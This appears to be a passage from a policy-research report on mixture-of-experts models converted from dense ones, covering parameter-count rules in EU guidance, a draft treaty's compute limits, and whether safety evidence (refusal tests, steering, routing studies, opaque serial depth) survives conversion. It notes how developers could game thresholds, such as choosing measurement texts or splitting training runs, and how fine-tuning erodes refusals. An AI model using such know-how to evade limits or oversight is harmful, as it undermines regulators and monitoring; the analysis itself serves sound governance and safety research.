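
The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) largely avoid the problem by using training compute instead of parameters. Under their indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission says developers typically use roughly this much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the usual rule of thumb, a billion parameters and 10²³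 FLOP imply about 17 trillion training tokens.

This conversion into FLOP supports counting active parameters. The guidelines use compute partly because it is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. For an MoE model, that calculation has to use active parameters, or the estimate will be many times too high. With 17 trillion tokens, a model would reach 10²³ FLOP at about a billion active parameters, whatever its total. But this is an inference from the arithmetic, and the Commission does not present it as an interpretation of the recital. The guidelines aren't binding, and they allow exceptions in both directions for models whose generality doesn't match their compute. They also don't treat a billion parameters as a minimum. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the reference models behind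 the threshold start at 600 million.

The Act's annexes also refer only to the number of parameters. Annex XII, in the text from the European Parliament and Council (2024), lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the information a provider must give companies that build on its model. Annex XI concerns documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It covers much the same technical information, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. Annex XIII gives the criteria by which the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk. These include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute, according to another law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

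The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) is clearer about which count to document, since its form has a field for "the total number of parameters of the model". The AI Office can request the figure to two significant digits, while national authorities and companies that build on the model see only which of eight size bands it falls in. Converting Mistral 7B into eight experts by copying would move it from the band of 5 to 15 billion to the band of 15 to 50 billion, while converting it by splitting would leave it in the same band.

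Another field on the form gives the computation needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. An official could estimate the active parameter count from this figure, because a model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Mixtral would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for that task, while a dense model with the same total parameter count would need about 9.3 × 10¹⁵.

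The architecture field is much less useful. Providers enter a general description of about twenty words, and the example given is "a transformer architecture", so a provider could convert a dense model to mixture-of-experts and leave the entry unchanged.

EU guidance therefore uses the total parameter count for documentation and implicitly favors the active count for deciding which models are general-purpose. The form doesn't bind the Commission when it applies Annex XIII. The ambiguity does less harm in the annex than it would in a threshold, because parameter count is one of several criteria and officials can consider both counts.

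### What each count measures

The active parameter count is a good guide to how much computation a model needs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts the arithmetic for processing a token at two FLOP per active parameter, so Mixtral needs about as much as a dense model with 13 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues say in their Mixtral announcement that the model runs at the same speed and cost as a 12.9-billion-parameter model.

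The total count indicates how much memory a model needs, because the computer has to store every expert in case a token needs it. At two bytes per parameter, Mixtral takes about 93 gigabytes, compared with 26 for a dense model with the same active count. The gap is larger in newer models. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) lists Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, at 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters. It would take about 1,350 gigabytes at the same precision, compared with 82 for a dense model with 41 billion parameters.

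Speed depends on both counts, since chips also spend time reading parameters from memory. If b tokens go through a layer together and choose their experts independently, the expected number of different experts that the chips must read is

n × (1 − (1 − k/n)ᵇ)

For Mixtral, this gives two experts for one token, about 5.5 for four tokens and 7.9 for sixteen. So when one person runs Mixtral on their own computer, the computer reads little more than the active parameters for each new token. When a company serves many people at once, its servers read nearly all the parameters, but each read serves more tokens. The claim that Mixtral runs at the speed of a 12.9-billion-parameter model is therefore accurate for arithmetic but not always for memory reads.

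Researchers also associate a model's total parameter count with how much it knows. In their Mistral 7B paper, Jiang and colleagues compared the model with Meta's Llama 2 models. It did as well on reasoning and comprehension as they would expect from a Llama 2 model more than three times its size, but only as well on knowledge as they would expect from one 1.9 times its size. They attribute the weaker knowledge result to the limited amount that 7 billion parameters can store.

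If this explanation is right, Mixtral's extra experts should help especially with knowledge. They may, but the published scores don't show it. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al.) reports that Mixtral scored 71.5% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, compared with 62.5% for Mistral 7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mixtral scored 74.4% and Mistral 7B scored 50.0%. The comparison isn't controlled, since Mixtral had different training data and more active parameters. Still, these results are hard to read as evidence that total parameters supply knowledge and active parameters supply reasoning.

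Neither count is a reliable guide to capability. Mixtral scored 70.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, while Llama 2 13B, a dense model with about the same active count, scored 55.6%. Llama 2 70B is larger than Mixtral by both counts, yet Mixtral did better on nine of the twelve benchmarks in the paper's main comparison. Better data or training, which parameter counts don't measure, probably explains much of Mixtral's advantage.

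Conversion shows the same problem without any difference in data. Copying the MLPs raises the total parameter count from 7.2 to 46.7 billion without changing capability. Resuming training may then improve capability, but it doesn't change the total or active count.

Models can also have the same total and active parameter counts but different designs. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) includes one model with eight experts per layer, four of them active, and another with 64 experts, 32 of them active. The experts in the second model are an eighth as large, so both models have 81.8 million active and 92.7 million total parameters. In each layer, the first model has 70 possible combinations of active experts, while the second has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) finds that using more and smaller experts makes a model more expressive, able to represent functions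 that a coarser one can't. In Ant Group's experiments, however, loss rose again once the experts became too small.

The active parameter count also stops measuring computation when a model reuses its parameters. Extra passes through the same blocks add computation but almost no parameters, so if a rule is meant to keep reasoning readable, capping total or active parameters would do almost nothing to achieve that.

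### When the active count is not a single number

Some models use more parameters on some tokens than on others. Suppose a developer adds eight idle experts to the eight copies of Mistral 7B's MLPs and sets k to four. A token that gets only idle experts uses 1.6 billion parameters, and one that gets four real experts uses 24.2 billion. If the average token gets two real experts, the average is 12.9 billion. The model would be under a 10-billion cap on some tokens and over it on others, so the rule would have to specify whether the cap applies to the average or the maximum.

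The average number of active parameters depends on the text the developer uses to measure it. *Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (2024) describes models that can use a varying number of experts, and reports their mean active parameters over several benchmarks and a collection of Wikipedia text. This is reasonable for reporting efficiency, but a developer trying to stay under a legal limit could choose texts that need few experts. The method also trains all the experts on every token but uses only some of them after training, so the active count equals the total during training and is much lower in use.

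Even when k is fixed, active parameters can be counted in different ways. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a small MoE model with 297 million total and 108 million active parameters. Of the active parameters, 82 million are in the tables for input and output tokens. The input table has a row of 320 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens, and the model reads only one row per token, but the paper counts all 41 million entries as active. In a model this small, leaving out the input table would lower the active count by more than a third. The paper also counts two experts per layer even when one of them has a weight of zero. It states these conventions and warns that equal active counts don't mean equal computation across dense and MoE models.

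Developers can also count active parameters at a finer level than whole experts. In *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025), each expert has three matrices of equal size, and the model uses all of the first but only a fraction of the other two. If the fraction is a tenth, ten of these experts use 10 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 12 matrices' worth of parameters, and four ordinary experts use 4 × 3 = 12. The two designs therefore have the same active count in the paper, but an official who counted whole experts would get 30 matrices for the ten experts and 12 for the four ordinary ones.

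A developer can still reduce the number of active parameters after training. *Efficiently Editing Mixture-of-Experts Models with Compressed Experts* (2025) starts from Phi-MoE, which has two active experts in each of its 32 layers. Replacing one of the two with a few short vectors lowers the active count by about a third, from 7.45 billion to 4.93 billion. A rule that capped active parameters at 5 billion would forbid the model before this edit and allow it afterwards.

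### Equivalent dense size

It would be convenient to combine both counts into one number, the size of a dense model that performs equally well. An informal formula takes their geometric mean:

equivalent dense size ≈ √(total × active)

For Mixtral, this gives √(46.7 × 12.9) ≈ 24.5 billion, which lies between the two counts. The formula is only a rule of thumb and does badly on the cases where the answer is known.

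The formula gives a freshly converted Mistral 7B with two active experts an equivalent size of 24.5 billion parameters, because it has the same counts as Mixtral. Its true equivalent is 7.2 billion, because it gives exactly the same outputs as a dense model of that size. Further training might bring the true equivalent closer to the formula's figure, at a rate that depends on the data and the length of the run. No formula that uses only the two counts can be right both before and after that training.

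The formula can also underestimate a model's equivalent size. It gives 3.9 billion parameters for Ant Group's Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. But Ling-mini-beta slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, so its equivalent size in that comparison was more than 1.5 times the formula's result.

The answer also depends on the task. Mistral 7B's advantage over Llama 2 was larger on reasoning than on knowledge, so even for two dense model families, no single ratio converts sizes in one to equivalent sizes in the other. Regulators who based a rule on equivalent size would have to choose the benchmarks and the dense family for comparison, then update both as training methods improved.

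Researchers often avoid the problem by holding computation constant. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) matches an MoE model to a dense one by activating enough experts to equal the size of the original MLP. It activates four experts if each is a quarter of the MLP's size, or eight if each is an eighth. Adding more inactive experts then takes more memory but almost no extra computation, so any improvement comes from the larger total parameter count. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* uses this approach for a dense model and ten MoE models, which all have 81.8 million active parameters and have totals of up to 765 million.

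That paper finds that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same data. Overfitting means learning the training text so closely that predictions on new text get worse. The benefit of a larger total parameter count therefore depends partly on how much fresh data the developer has. A good formula for equivalent dense size would need the data and the training run as inputs. It would then be a prediction of capability, and a limit on parameters is supposed to avoid that difficult step.

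### The case for counting parameters anyway

The best argument for writing a rule in parameters is that officials can check compliance from the model file. The total parameter count is the sum of the sizes of the file's arrays, which a short program can compute in minutes. By contrast, an inspector who arrives after training has to rely on the developer's records to check training compute. The total doesn't depend on k or on a choice of test texts, and it is an upper limit on the active count. It also determines how much memory the model needs, which helps determine who can run a copy.

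A crude measure can also be good enough if it only decides which models to inspect more closely. In *Executive Order 14110*, size was one of several conditions, so a large but harmless model would not have met the definition. When total parameters are used this way, the errors with converted models are mostly on the side of caution. A newly copied model that behaves exactly like its small dense parent might be inspected unnecessarily, but an inspection is far less burdensome than a ban.

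The total parameter count is a much weaker limit on capability. Mistral 7B did better than Llama 2 13B on every benchmark in the Mistral 7B paper, so a cap of 10 billion parameters would have allowed the stronger model and forbidden the weaker one. A cap also gives developers a reason to train small models for longer and to reuse parameters in loops, neither of which increases the total.

The number of parameters in a model's file can also be ambiguous. Until training makes the experts different, a developer can store one copy of each MLP with an instruction that all eight experts use it. The file then holds 7.2 billion parameters, and the model computes the same function as one that stores all 46.7 billion. If the experts are made from masks, a rule would have to specify whether the mask entries are parameters. Four masks over Mistral 7B's MLPs would have about 22.5 billion entries, each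 either one or zero. Officials could require developers to count every expert separately, even when several share the same stored numbers. That would prevent developers from lowering the count by storing a single copy, but a dense model and a fresh conversion with identical outputs would again get very different counts.

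## How much capability conversion adds, and at what cost

Copying a dense model's MLPs adds no capability, so any gain comes from the training that follows. A developer could instead spend the same compute on training the dense model for longer, or on training a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model from random starting values. Conversion does well against longer dense training in several experiments, but much less well against an MoE model trained from scratch.

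### The 2022 experiments

In their main comparison, Komatsuzaki and colleagues started from the same checkpoint and trained an upcycled (converted) model and the original dense model further on the same data. They measured the extra training in time on Google's TPU chips, relative to the time the original training had taken. The two models performed about equally after very little extra training, but the upcycled models performed better after more.

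ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, was tested on classifying ImageNet images after seeing ten labelled examples of each class. Raising its accuracy by at least 1% took 58% extra training for the dense model and 13% for the upcycled one. The upcycled language models T5-Large and T5-Base beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, after 46% and 55% extra training respectively.

An upcycled model might perform better simply because it is larger than its parent. To check this, Komatsuzaki and colleagues also enlarged a dense T5 model by copying whole layers until it ran at about the same speed as the MoE model. The deeper dense model improved quickly but stayed behind the upcycled one. They also converted ViT-B/16 at several points in its training, and the advantage over further dense training was about the same each time. Longer training before conversion therefore doesn't seem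 to make a model a worse starting point.

These experiments benefited from a learning rate that continued smoothly from the original run and from access to the original data. Doubov, Sardana and Chiley, who repeated the comparison on newer language models in a 2024 study at Databricks, point out that developers who start from an open model usually have neither advantage.

### Training an MoE model from scratch

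Komatsuzaki and colleagues also trained MoE models from random starting values. The language model trained this way needed about 120% of the dense parent's original training budget to catch up with the upcycled model. They attribute its faster progress to a higher learning rate and to experts that could develop independently from the beginning. For budgets well above the parent's, they suggest training from scratch may be better.

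The 120% figure leaves out the compute used to train the parent. When the two models reached equal performance, each had used about 1.2 times the parent's training compute since its own training began. Including the parent's training brings the upcycled model's total to about 2.2 times. A developer who has no dense model yet, and wants only the final MoE model, would therefore do better to skip the dense stage.

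Muennighoff and colleagues compared upcycling their earlier dense model, OLMo-1B, with training from scratch. They found that upcycling had limited benefits unless the compute budget was small, and they trained OLMoE from scratch on 5.1 trillion tokens. This finding is less favourable than the 2022 result but compatible with it, because the dense parent gives the converted model a head start of a fixed size, which matters less the longer both models train.

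### Equal compute, slower answers

Doubov, Sardana and Chiley gave the dense and converted models the same number of training FLOP. They started from dense models with 436 million parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens, and dense models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 354 billion tokens. Each converted model had eight experts per layer, two of them active. They then trained both the dense and converted models on better data than in the first phase.

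The converted models usually reached a lower loss than the dense models, which stopped improving sooner. But conversion significantly improved the average score on 35 tasks only after further training that used 20% to 40% of the parent model's original compute. At 40%, the relative gain was up to 20% for the smaller model and under 15% for the larger. A relative gain of 20% would raise a score from 0.30 to 0.36. The study did not include an MoE model trained from scratch.

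The converted models were also slower to run. On Nvidia's H100 chips, with many requests at once, the maximum rate of output fell as follows:

| Dense model | Converted model | Fall with one active expert | Fall with two active experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 436 million parameters | 1.6 billion | 37% | 44% |
| 1.4 billion | 6.7 billion | 34% | 38% |
| 8 billion | 47 billion | 36% | 44% |

With one active expert, the converted model is slower than its parent, although it does about as much arithmetic per token. Doubov, Sardana and Chiley suggest that this is because the extra experts take up memory that could otherwise hold more requests, and because the software was probably less well optimized for MoE models.

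The slowdown matters if a model reasons at length before answering, though it doesn't affect the capability a developer gets per training FLOP. At a 44% slowdown, the dense parent can write about 1.8 times as many tokens as the converted model on the same chips in the same time. If the dense model used the extra tokens to reason for longer, some of the benefit of conversion would disappear. The benchmark scores don't capture this because the study equalized training compute but not the chip time used to answer.

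### Results from 2026

Newer experiments cover a much wider range of training lengths. At the short end, Shan and colleagues trained speech-translation models with one pass through about 6,900 hours of speech. They scored the models in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The dense model, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 19.66. Plain copying scored 17.19, copying with noise 18.36, and Drop-Upcycling, which replaces some of the copied weights, 18.85. Merging separately trained experts also did worse than the dense model. Only their own method, SPRI, beat the dense model, scoring 22.24.

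With so little training, four existing conversion methods produced a worse model than ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the shared expert, which doubled the layer's initial output in the plain-copy version but not in SPRI. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well plain copying would have worked without a shared expert. It also covers only one task and one small model.

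Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DivMoE*, trained their converted models on 500 billion tokens. They report that conversion can fail almost completely when the experts are small and all come from one dense model. Their averages over fifteen benchmarks, for models based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, were:

| Method | Experts | Source of the experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Small | None | 22.2% |
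| Drop-Upcycling | Full-sized | One dense model | 50.2% |
| Drop-Upcycling | Small | One dense model | 23.2% |
| NVIDIA's method for small experts | Small | One dense model | 51.1% |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Full-sized | Separately trained copies | 51.6% |
| DivMoE without its routing rule | Small | Four separately trained copies | 52.5% |
| DivMoE | Small | Four separately trained copies | 55.6% |

To build DivMoE, Lou and colleagues made four copies of the dense model and trained them on mathematics, code, academic text and web text, with 10 billion tokens each. They cut each copy's MLPs in half, which gave eight experts per layer. For each token, the router selects the higher-scoring half from each copy, then uses the two highest-scoring selections. These come from different copies but can be the same half of the MLP, in which case the layer uses two versions of that half and omits the other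 half.

Small experts from a single source do not generally cause a collapse. NVIDIA's method in the table uses both and scores 51.1%. The larger Marco-MoE model, described below, combines small experts, one dense parent and Drop-Upcycling, and it performs well. But it also rescales the expert weights and trains about ten times as long, so the collapse may depend on details of the set-up.

"Near-random" is a loose description of the failed model. It scored 42.0% on MMLU, where guessing among four answers gives 25%, but only 32.5% on BoolQ, where guessing between yes and no gives about 50%. A score well below chance suggests a problem with how the model answered, in addition to any lack of knowledge. Lou and colleagues also report two very different scores on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, 68.5% and 45.3%, for what appears to be the same DivMoE model, so the exact gaps between methods deserve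 some caution.

The most useful comparison for an architecture rule is between DivMoE and a dense model that Lou and colleagues trained on the same 540 billion tokens. DivMoE scored about two points higher. If that gap applies to the fifteen-benchmark average, the dense model scored about 53.6%, higher than every conversion method in the table except DivMoE. The two models did not use equal compute, since DivMoE had about 2.4 billion active parameters by the paper's count and the dense model had 1.7 billion.

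In one of the longer training efforts, Jiang and colleagues trained the Marco-MoE models on 5.1 trillion tokens. The larger model, with 17.3 billion total and 0.86 billion active parameters, averaged 63.7% on fifteen English benchmarks. Qwen3-4B, a dense model with more than four times as many active parameters, averaged 63.3%. On general multilingual benchmarks, the Marco-MoE model scored 50.9% and Qwen3-4B scored 48.3%. The dense model scored higher on some tests, including MMLU (75.2% to 72.8%) and GSM8K (81.7% to 76.4%).

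Jiang and colleagues list the training compute as 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP for their model and 8.64 × 10²³ for Qwen3-4B, which is 5.5 times as much. The figure for their model appears to include the compute used to train its parent, Qwen3-0.6B. By the usual rule of thumb, the training run after conversion took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Training the parent on 36 trillion tokens would account for the other 1.3 × 10²³, or 83% of the total. Qwen3-4B took about 33 times as much compute as the run after conversion alone.

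Neither ratio measures what conversion contributes, because the two models were trained on different data. Jiang and colleagues used larger models to translate, rewrite and generate much of theirs. In a separate test on a dense four-billion-parameter model, a training mix that was half translated science and mathematics text raised the average on a multilingual knowledge benchmark from 64.2% to 65.6%. Jiang and colleagues also compared an upcycled model with one trained from scratch. The upcycled model's loss fell much faster, but the comparison covered only the first 100 billion tokens, or 2% of the length of the full run, when starting from trained weights helps most.

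Another entry in the results suggests that the parent's compute was not used especially efficiently, at least for English. Trinity Nano, an MoE model with 1.09 billion active parameters, averaged 56.7% on the English benchmarks with a listed 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, while the smaller Marco-MoE model averaged 57.5% with 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. But the Marco model was far better in other languages, which was the purpose of the project.

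### Where conversions fall under the draft treaty

MIRI's draft sets its limits in training FLOP, so one can work out how long a converted model may train:

tokens = FLOP limit ÷ (6 × active parameters)

Mistral 7B with eight copies of each MLP, two of them active, has 12.9 billion active parameters, so each token of training takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The Whitelist does not apply to the run up to 10²² FLOP, or about 130 billion tokens. Above 10²³ FLOP, or about 1.3 trillion tokens, the run is illegal whatever the model's architecture if it counts as further training of an older model. If only one expert were active, the developer could train on about 230 billion tokens before the Whitelist applied.

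The published conversions fall on both sides of the lower threshold:

| Conversion | Active parameters | Further tokens | FLOP after conversion | Share of parent's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubov, Sardana and Chiley, from 1.4 billion parameters | 2.2 billion | 90 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 40% |
| DivMoE, from Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 billion | 500 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 2% |
| DivMoE, from Qwen3-4B | 3.6 billion | 500 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.3% |
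| Smaller Marco-MoE | 0.6 billion | 5.1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² | 14% |
| Larger Marco-MoE | 0.86 billion | 5.1 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 20% |

These estimates use the rule of thumb, and the first row assumes the longest-trained parent. The first two runs would need no approval. The third is just over the limit and would have stayed below it if training had stopped at 460 billion tokens. None of the five runs comes near 10²³.

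The Marco-MoE runs also show why officials would need to decide what counts as a single run. Jiang and colleagues trained in four stages with different data. For the larger model, the first stage took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, but each of the other three took less than 10²². If the stages counted separately, the Whitelist would not apply to most of them.

The upper limit could give developers an odd incentive to argue that conversion creates a new model, as long as the result is on the Whitelist. Further training of a model that predates the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP, but pre-training of a new model may use up to 10²⁴. If inspectors treated the converted Mistral as new, its limit would rise from 1.3 trillion tokens to about 13 trillion. A new architecture isn't necessarily a new model, and a sensible inspector would probably point to the copied weights, but the draft would be safer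 if it said that conversion doesn't make a model new.

Suppose that a worthwhile conversion requires further training with at least 20% of the parent's compute, as Doubov, Sardana and Chiley found. Under these limits, a developer could then convert a parent that took up to 5 × 10²² FLOP to train without any inspection, and one that took up to 5 × 10²³ with approval. Converting a larger parent would take more than 10²³ FLOP and be illegal. This would rule out converting the dozens of existing models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

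However, the 20% figure comes from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and DivMoE did slightly better than continued dense training after a run that used only 2% as much compute as its parent's training. If that result holds up and extends to larger models, a useful conversion of a 10²⁴-FLOP parent might take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, well within the permitted range.

### Whether the saving is "dramatic"

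Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "dramatically" cut the computation needed to build more powerful general systems. An official could argue that the restriction covers conversion, because the converted ViT-B/16 made its gain with less than a quarter of the extra training the dense model needed. Separating the sources of the saving weakens this argument.

A large part of the gain from conversion comes from using an MoE model at all. Muennighoff and colleagues found that MoE models trained about twice as fast as dense models with the same number of active parameters, and Ant Group found a sevenfold saving for a model with many small experts. Both groups trained their models from scratch, so a developer can get these savings without converting a model. An official who considers the savings dramatic has a reason to restrict all MoE layers, whether or not they came from conversion.

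Conversion also saves compute by reusing a trained model. This saving can be very large, but it comes from the parent's training and is available to anyone who fine-tunes a model. Lou and colleagues report that their model based on Qwen3-4B matched Moonlight-MoE, which was trained from scratch with substantially more compute. That comparison leaves out the training of Qwen3-4B, which took about eighty times as much compute as the run after conversion. The saving also can't exceed the compute spent training the parent, and it can shrink to nothing in a long training run, as the from-scratch comparison in 2022 showed.

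Further training would have improved the dense model too, so the contribution of conversion is the difference between a converted model and a dense one after equal further training. By this measure, conversion produced a loss of up to 2.5 BLEU points in Shan and colleagues' experiment, a gain of about two points in DivMoE, and relative gains of up to 20% at Databricks.

In the ViT-B/16 result, the dense model needed about 4.5 times as much extra training compute as the converted model (58 ÷ 13), or about 1.4 times as much counting the original training as well (158 ÷ 113). On the threefold yearly trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a factor of 4.5 is worth about sixteen months of progress and a factor of 1.4 about four. The comparison is rough, because the trend describes language models and the 4.5 comes from one small gain in one vision model.

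The lower number applies to a developer who has to train everything, since it includes the compute used to train the parent. The higher number matters more to the treaty's designers, because a treaty can control new training but can't recover the compute that went into existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that a breakthrough in the efficiency of fine-tuning could endanger the agreement, and a method that gets 4.5 times as much out of each additional FLOP would be such a breakthrough.

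The evidence for a saving that large is thin. It comes from an early stage of further training, when the head start is most valuable, and no later language-model study reports a comparable saving over continued dense training. On present evidence, "dramatically" overstates what conversion adds. But the size of the saving hardly matters under the broader wording of MIRI's commentary, which would probably also restrict work such as SPRI or DivMoE that improves on earlier conversion methods by a few points.

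## Whether safety evidence about the dense model still holds after conversion

A developer who converts a dense model to a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model may already have evidence about the dense model's safety. How much of it still applies depends on what kind of evidence it is. Behavioural tests record how a model responds to particular prompts. Findings about a model's internals describe what happens inside it as it responds, for example which vectors accompany a refusal. Structural arguments rely only on the model's design, so they hold whatever values training gives the weights.

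### Behavioural tests

A newly converted model whose router weights sum to one gives the same outputs as its dense parent, so any test that only sends prompts and reads answers will give the same result. If the parent refused 950 of 1,000 prohibited requests, the converted model will too, apart from rare cases where a rounding difference changes the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. If the weights don't sum to one, the outputs differ, and the developer has to repeat the tests even before training resumes.

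Some safety tests involve fine-tuning the model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, or how easily someone could remove its refusals. These results don't carry over to the converted model, even immediately after conversion. The converted model has more weights to adjust, and its router determines which experts each training example changes, so two models that give identical answers can respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

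Further training can change any behaviour, which is a familiar problem in dense models. *Automatic Expert Discovery in LLM Upcycling via Sparse Interpolated Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) cites an earlier paper titled *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* Training after a conversion is often much longer than ordinary fine-tuning, at 500 billion tokens for DivMoE and 5.1 trillion for Marco-MoE. If most of that training rewards the model for predicting text, little of it rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

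The number of active experts, k, also affects the outputs once the experts differ. While the experts are identical and their weights sum to one, changing k has no effect. After they diverge, the model behaves differently with two active experts than with four, so a safety test of one configuration is only indirect evidence about the other. In the ordinarily trained models described earlier, doubling k barely changed average benchmark scores, but average scores are weak evidence about rare failures, such as a refusal that fails once in a thousand requests.

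### Findings about internals

At the moment of conversion, the vectors that pass from block to block are the same as in the dense model. A probe, which is a small classifier that detects a concept in those vectors, therefore works as before. Steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors to shift its behaviour, also still works. The added vector may change which experts the router picks, but this makes no difference while the experts are identical. Findings about individual neurons (the entries of an MLP's intermediate vector) also still hold, but each neuron now exists in several copies, so a researcher has to switch it off in every expert that a token might use.

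After further training, the experts differ, so sending a token to a different expert changes the computation. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) took four steering methods designed for dense models and tested them on Mixtral. The methods succeeded 9.5% of the time on average, and 51.8% when the researchers made the model keep the experts it would have chosen without steering. The steering vectors had evidently been sending tokens to the wrong experts. This is the closest available evidence about a converted model, since Mixtral was reportedly upcycled (Muennighoff and colleagues). But it doesn't show what conversion did to any particular steering vector, because the researchers didn't take these vectors from Mixtral's dense parent.

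Zhang and colleagues propose a repair that removes the part of the steering vector that changes the router's scores. A router computes its scores as z = Rh, where h is the token's vector and R is the router's matrix, so adding a steering vector u changes the scores by Ru. The method adds only the remainder, v, for which Rv = 0. Mixtral's router matrix has eight rows and its token vectors have 4,096 entries, so at least 4,088 independent directions leave all eight scores unchanged. The steering can still affect routers in later layers, so at selected layers the method also restores the scores from a run without steering. Across six MoE models, it raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%.

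Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that a refusal signal known from dense models also appears in three MoE models. Routing statistics don't reliably locate this signal, although some researchers think that a few experts carry much of an MoE model's safety behaviour. The team also reports that routing did not interfere with their tools, which is hard to reconcile with the result in *RARE*, especially as both teams tested Mixtral. An evaluator can't assume either outcome and has to check each tool again on the converted model.

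### Routing of harmful and harmless prompts

The router is a new component, so studies of the dense parent contain no evidence about it. Developers might be able to monitor the router if it routed harmful requests differently, but the differences seem small. Zhang and colleagues compared routing patterns using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.10 between harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and structure, compared with about 0.23 between randomly paired requests. Prompting a model to refuse a task changed the routing even less, by 0.03 for coding tasks and 0.01 for translation. Routing in these models depends much more on the subject of a request than on its intent or the model's response.

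A small study of Mixtral, which has 256 experts across all its layers, supports the same conclusion. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* found that 80% of the routing went to the 176 most-used experts for harmless prompts and to the 174 most-used for harmful ones. The study was a course project with only ten prompts in each group, so it would have missed small differences.

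Routing can also change after a developer has studied it. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning makes the routing of harmful inputs drift significantly from the safety-trained model's routing, even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. A converted model's router starts from random values, so it has much more to learn than the routers in those experiments. A routing study done early in training may therefore not describe the finished model.

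### Whether experts are easier to interpret

Conversion may eventually make a model easier to study. Many neurons in dense models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so it is hard to work out what each one does. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested for this in twelve dense and MoE models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and pieces of LaTeX code. They trained probes to detect each concept using between one and 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough, the model probably has a neuron largely dedicated to that concept.

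Probes that used one neuron did much better on MoE experts than on dense MLPs. They did better on OLMoE, which has about a billion active parameters, than on a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. The advantage was largest in models that use a small share of their experts per token, and smaller in Mixtral, which uses a quarter. Herbst and colleagues attribute this pattern to sparse routing. But Mixtral was reportedly converted from a dense model, so its experts would have started with that model's polysemantic neurons. This could also explain part of its weaker result, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

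The method also favours MoE models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any expert in any layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, which gives 6,144 candidates, while a dense model has only one MLP per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. These choices make sense for measuring how cleanly the best expert represents a concept, but they probably exaggerate how much easier the whole model is to understand than a dense one.

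*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds the same advantage in toy models trained on artificial data, but leaves open whether it extends to large transformers. In those toy models, experts organised around coherent groups of features when their starting values favoured it. Plain upcycling gives every expert the same starting values, which do not favour such grouping.

Even if the finished model is easier to interpret, the developer can't assume that old findings about the dense model's neurons still hold. Their accuracy should depend on how far training has moved the experts, which depended heavily on the learning rate in the experiments by He and colleagues. The old findings are therefore a reasonable first guess only if the learning rate was low, and the experiments didn't check any findings of this kind.

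### Opaque serial depth

The main structural argument is that an ordinary transformer can't reason at length without writing down some of its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this precise by formally defining opaque serial depth.

Opaque serial depth measures how many steps a model must compute one after another between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model those points are the input and output tokens, so the measure covers the computation behind a single new token. The definition represents the model as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation takes at most two numbers, as addition does, or applies a function such as σ to one. Operations that don't depend on each other's results can happen at the same time, so the depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path through it. The depth of a model is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit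 that computes the same function. The size limit excludes a giant table that lists the right output for every input, which would be shallow but useless.

The paper illustrates the counting with a tiny network. It takes one number as input, passes it through two hidden layers of four numbers each, and returns one number:

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights at the same time (one step) and applies σ (one step).
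2. Each number in the second hidden layer requires four multiplications at the same time (one step), an addition of the four products in pairs (two steps), and σ (one step).
3. The output requires four multiplications (one step) and another addition of four products (two steps).

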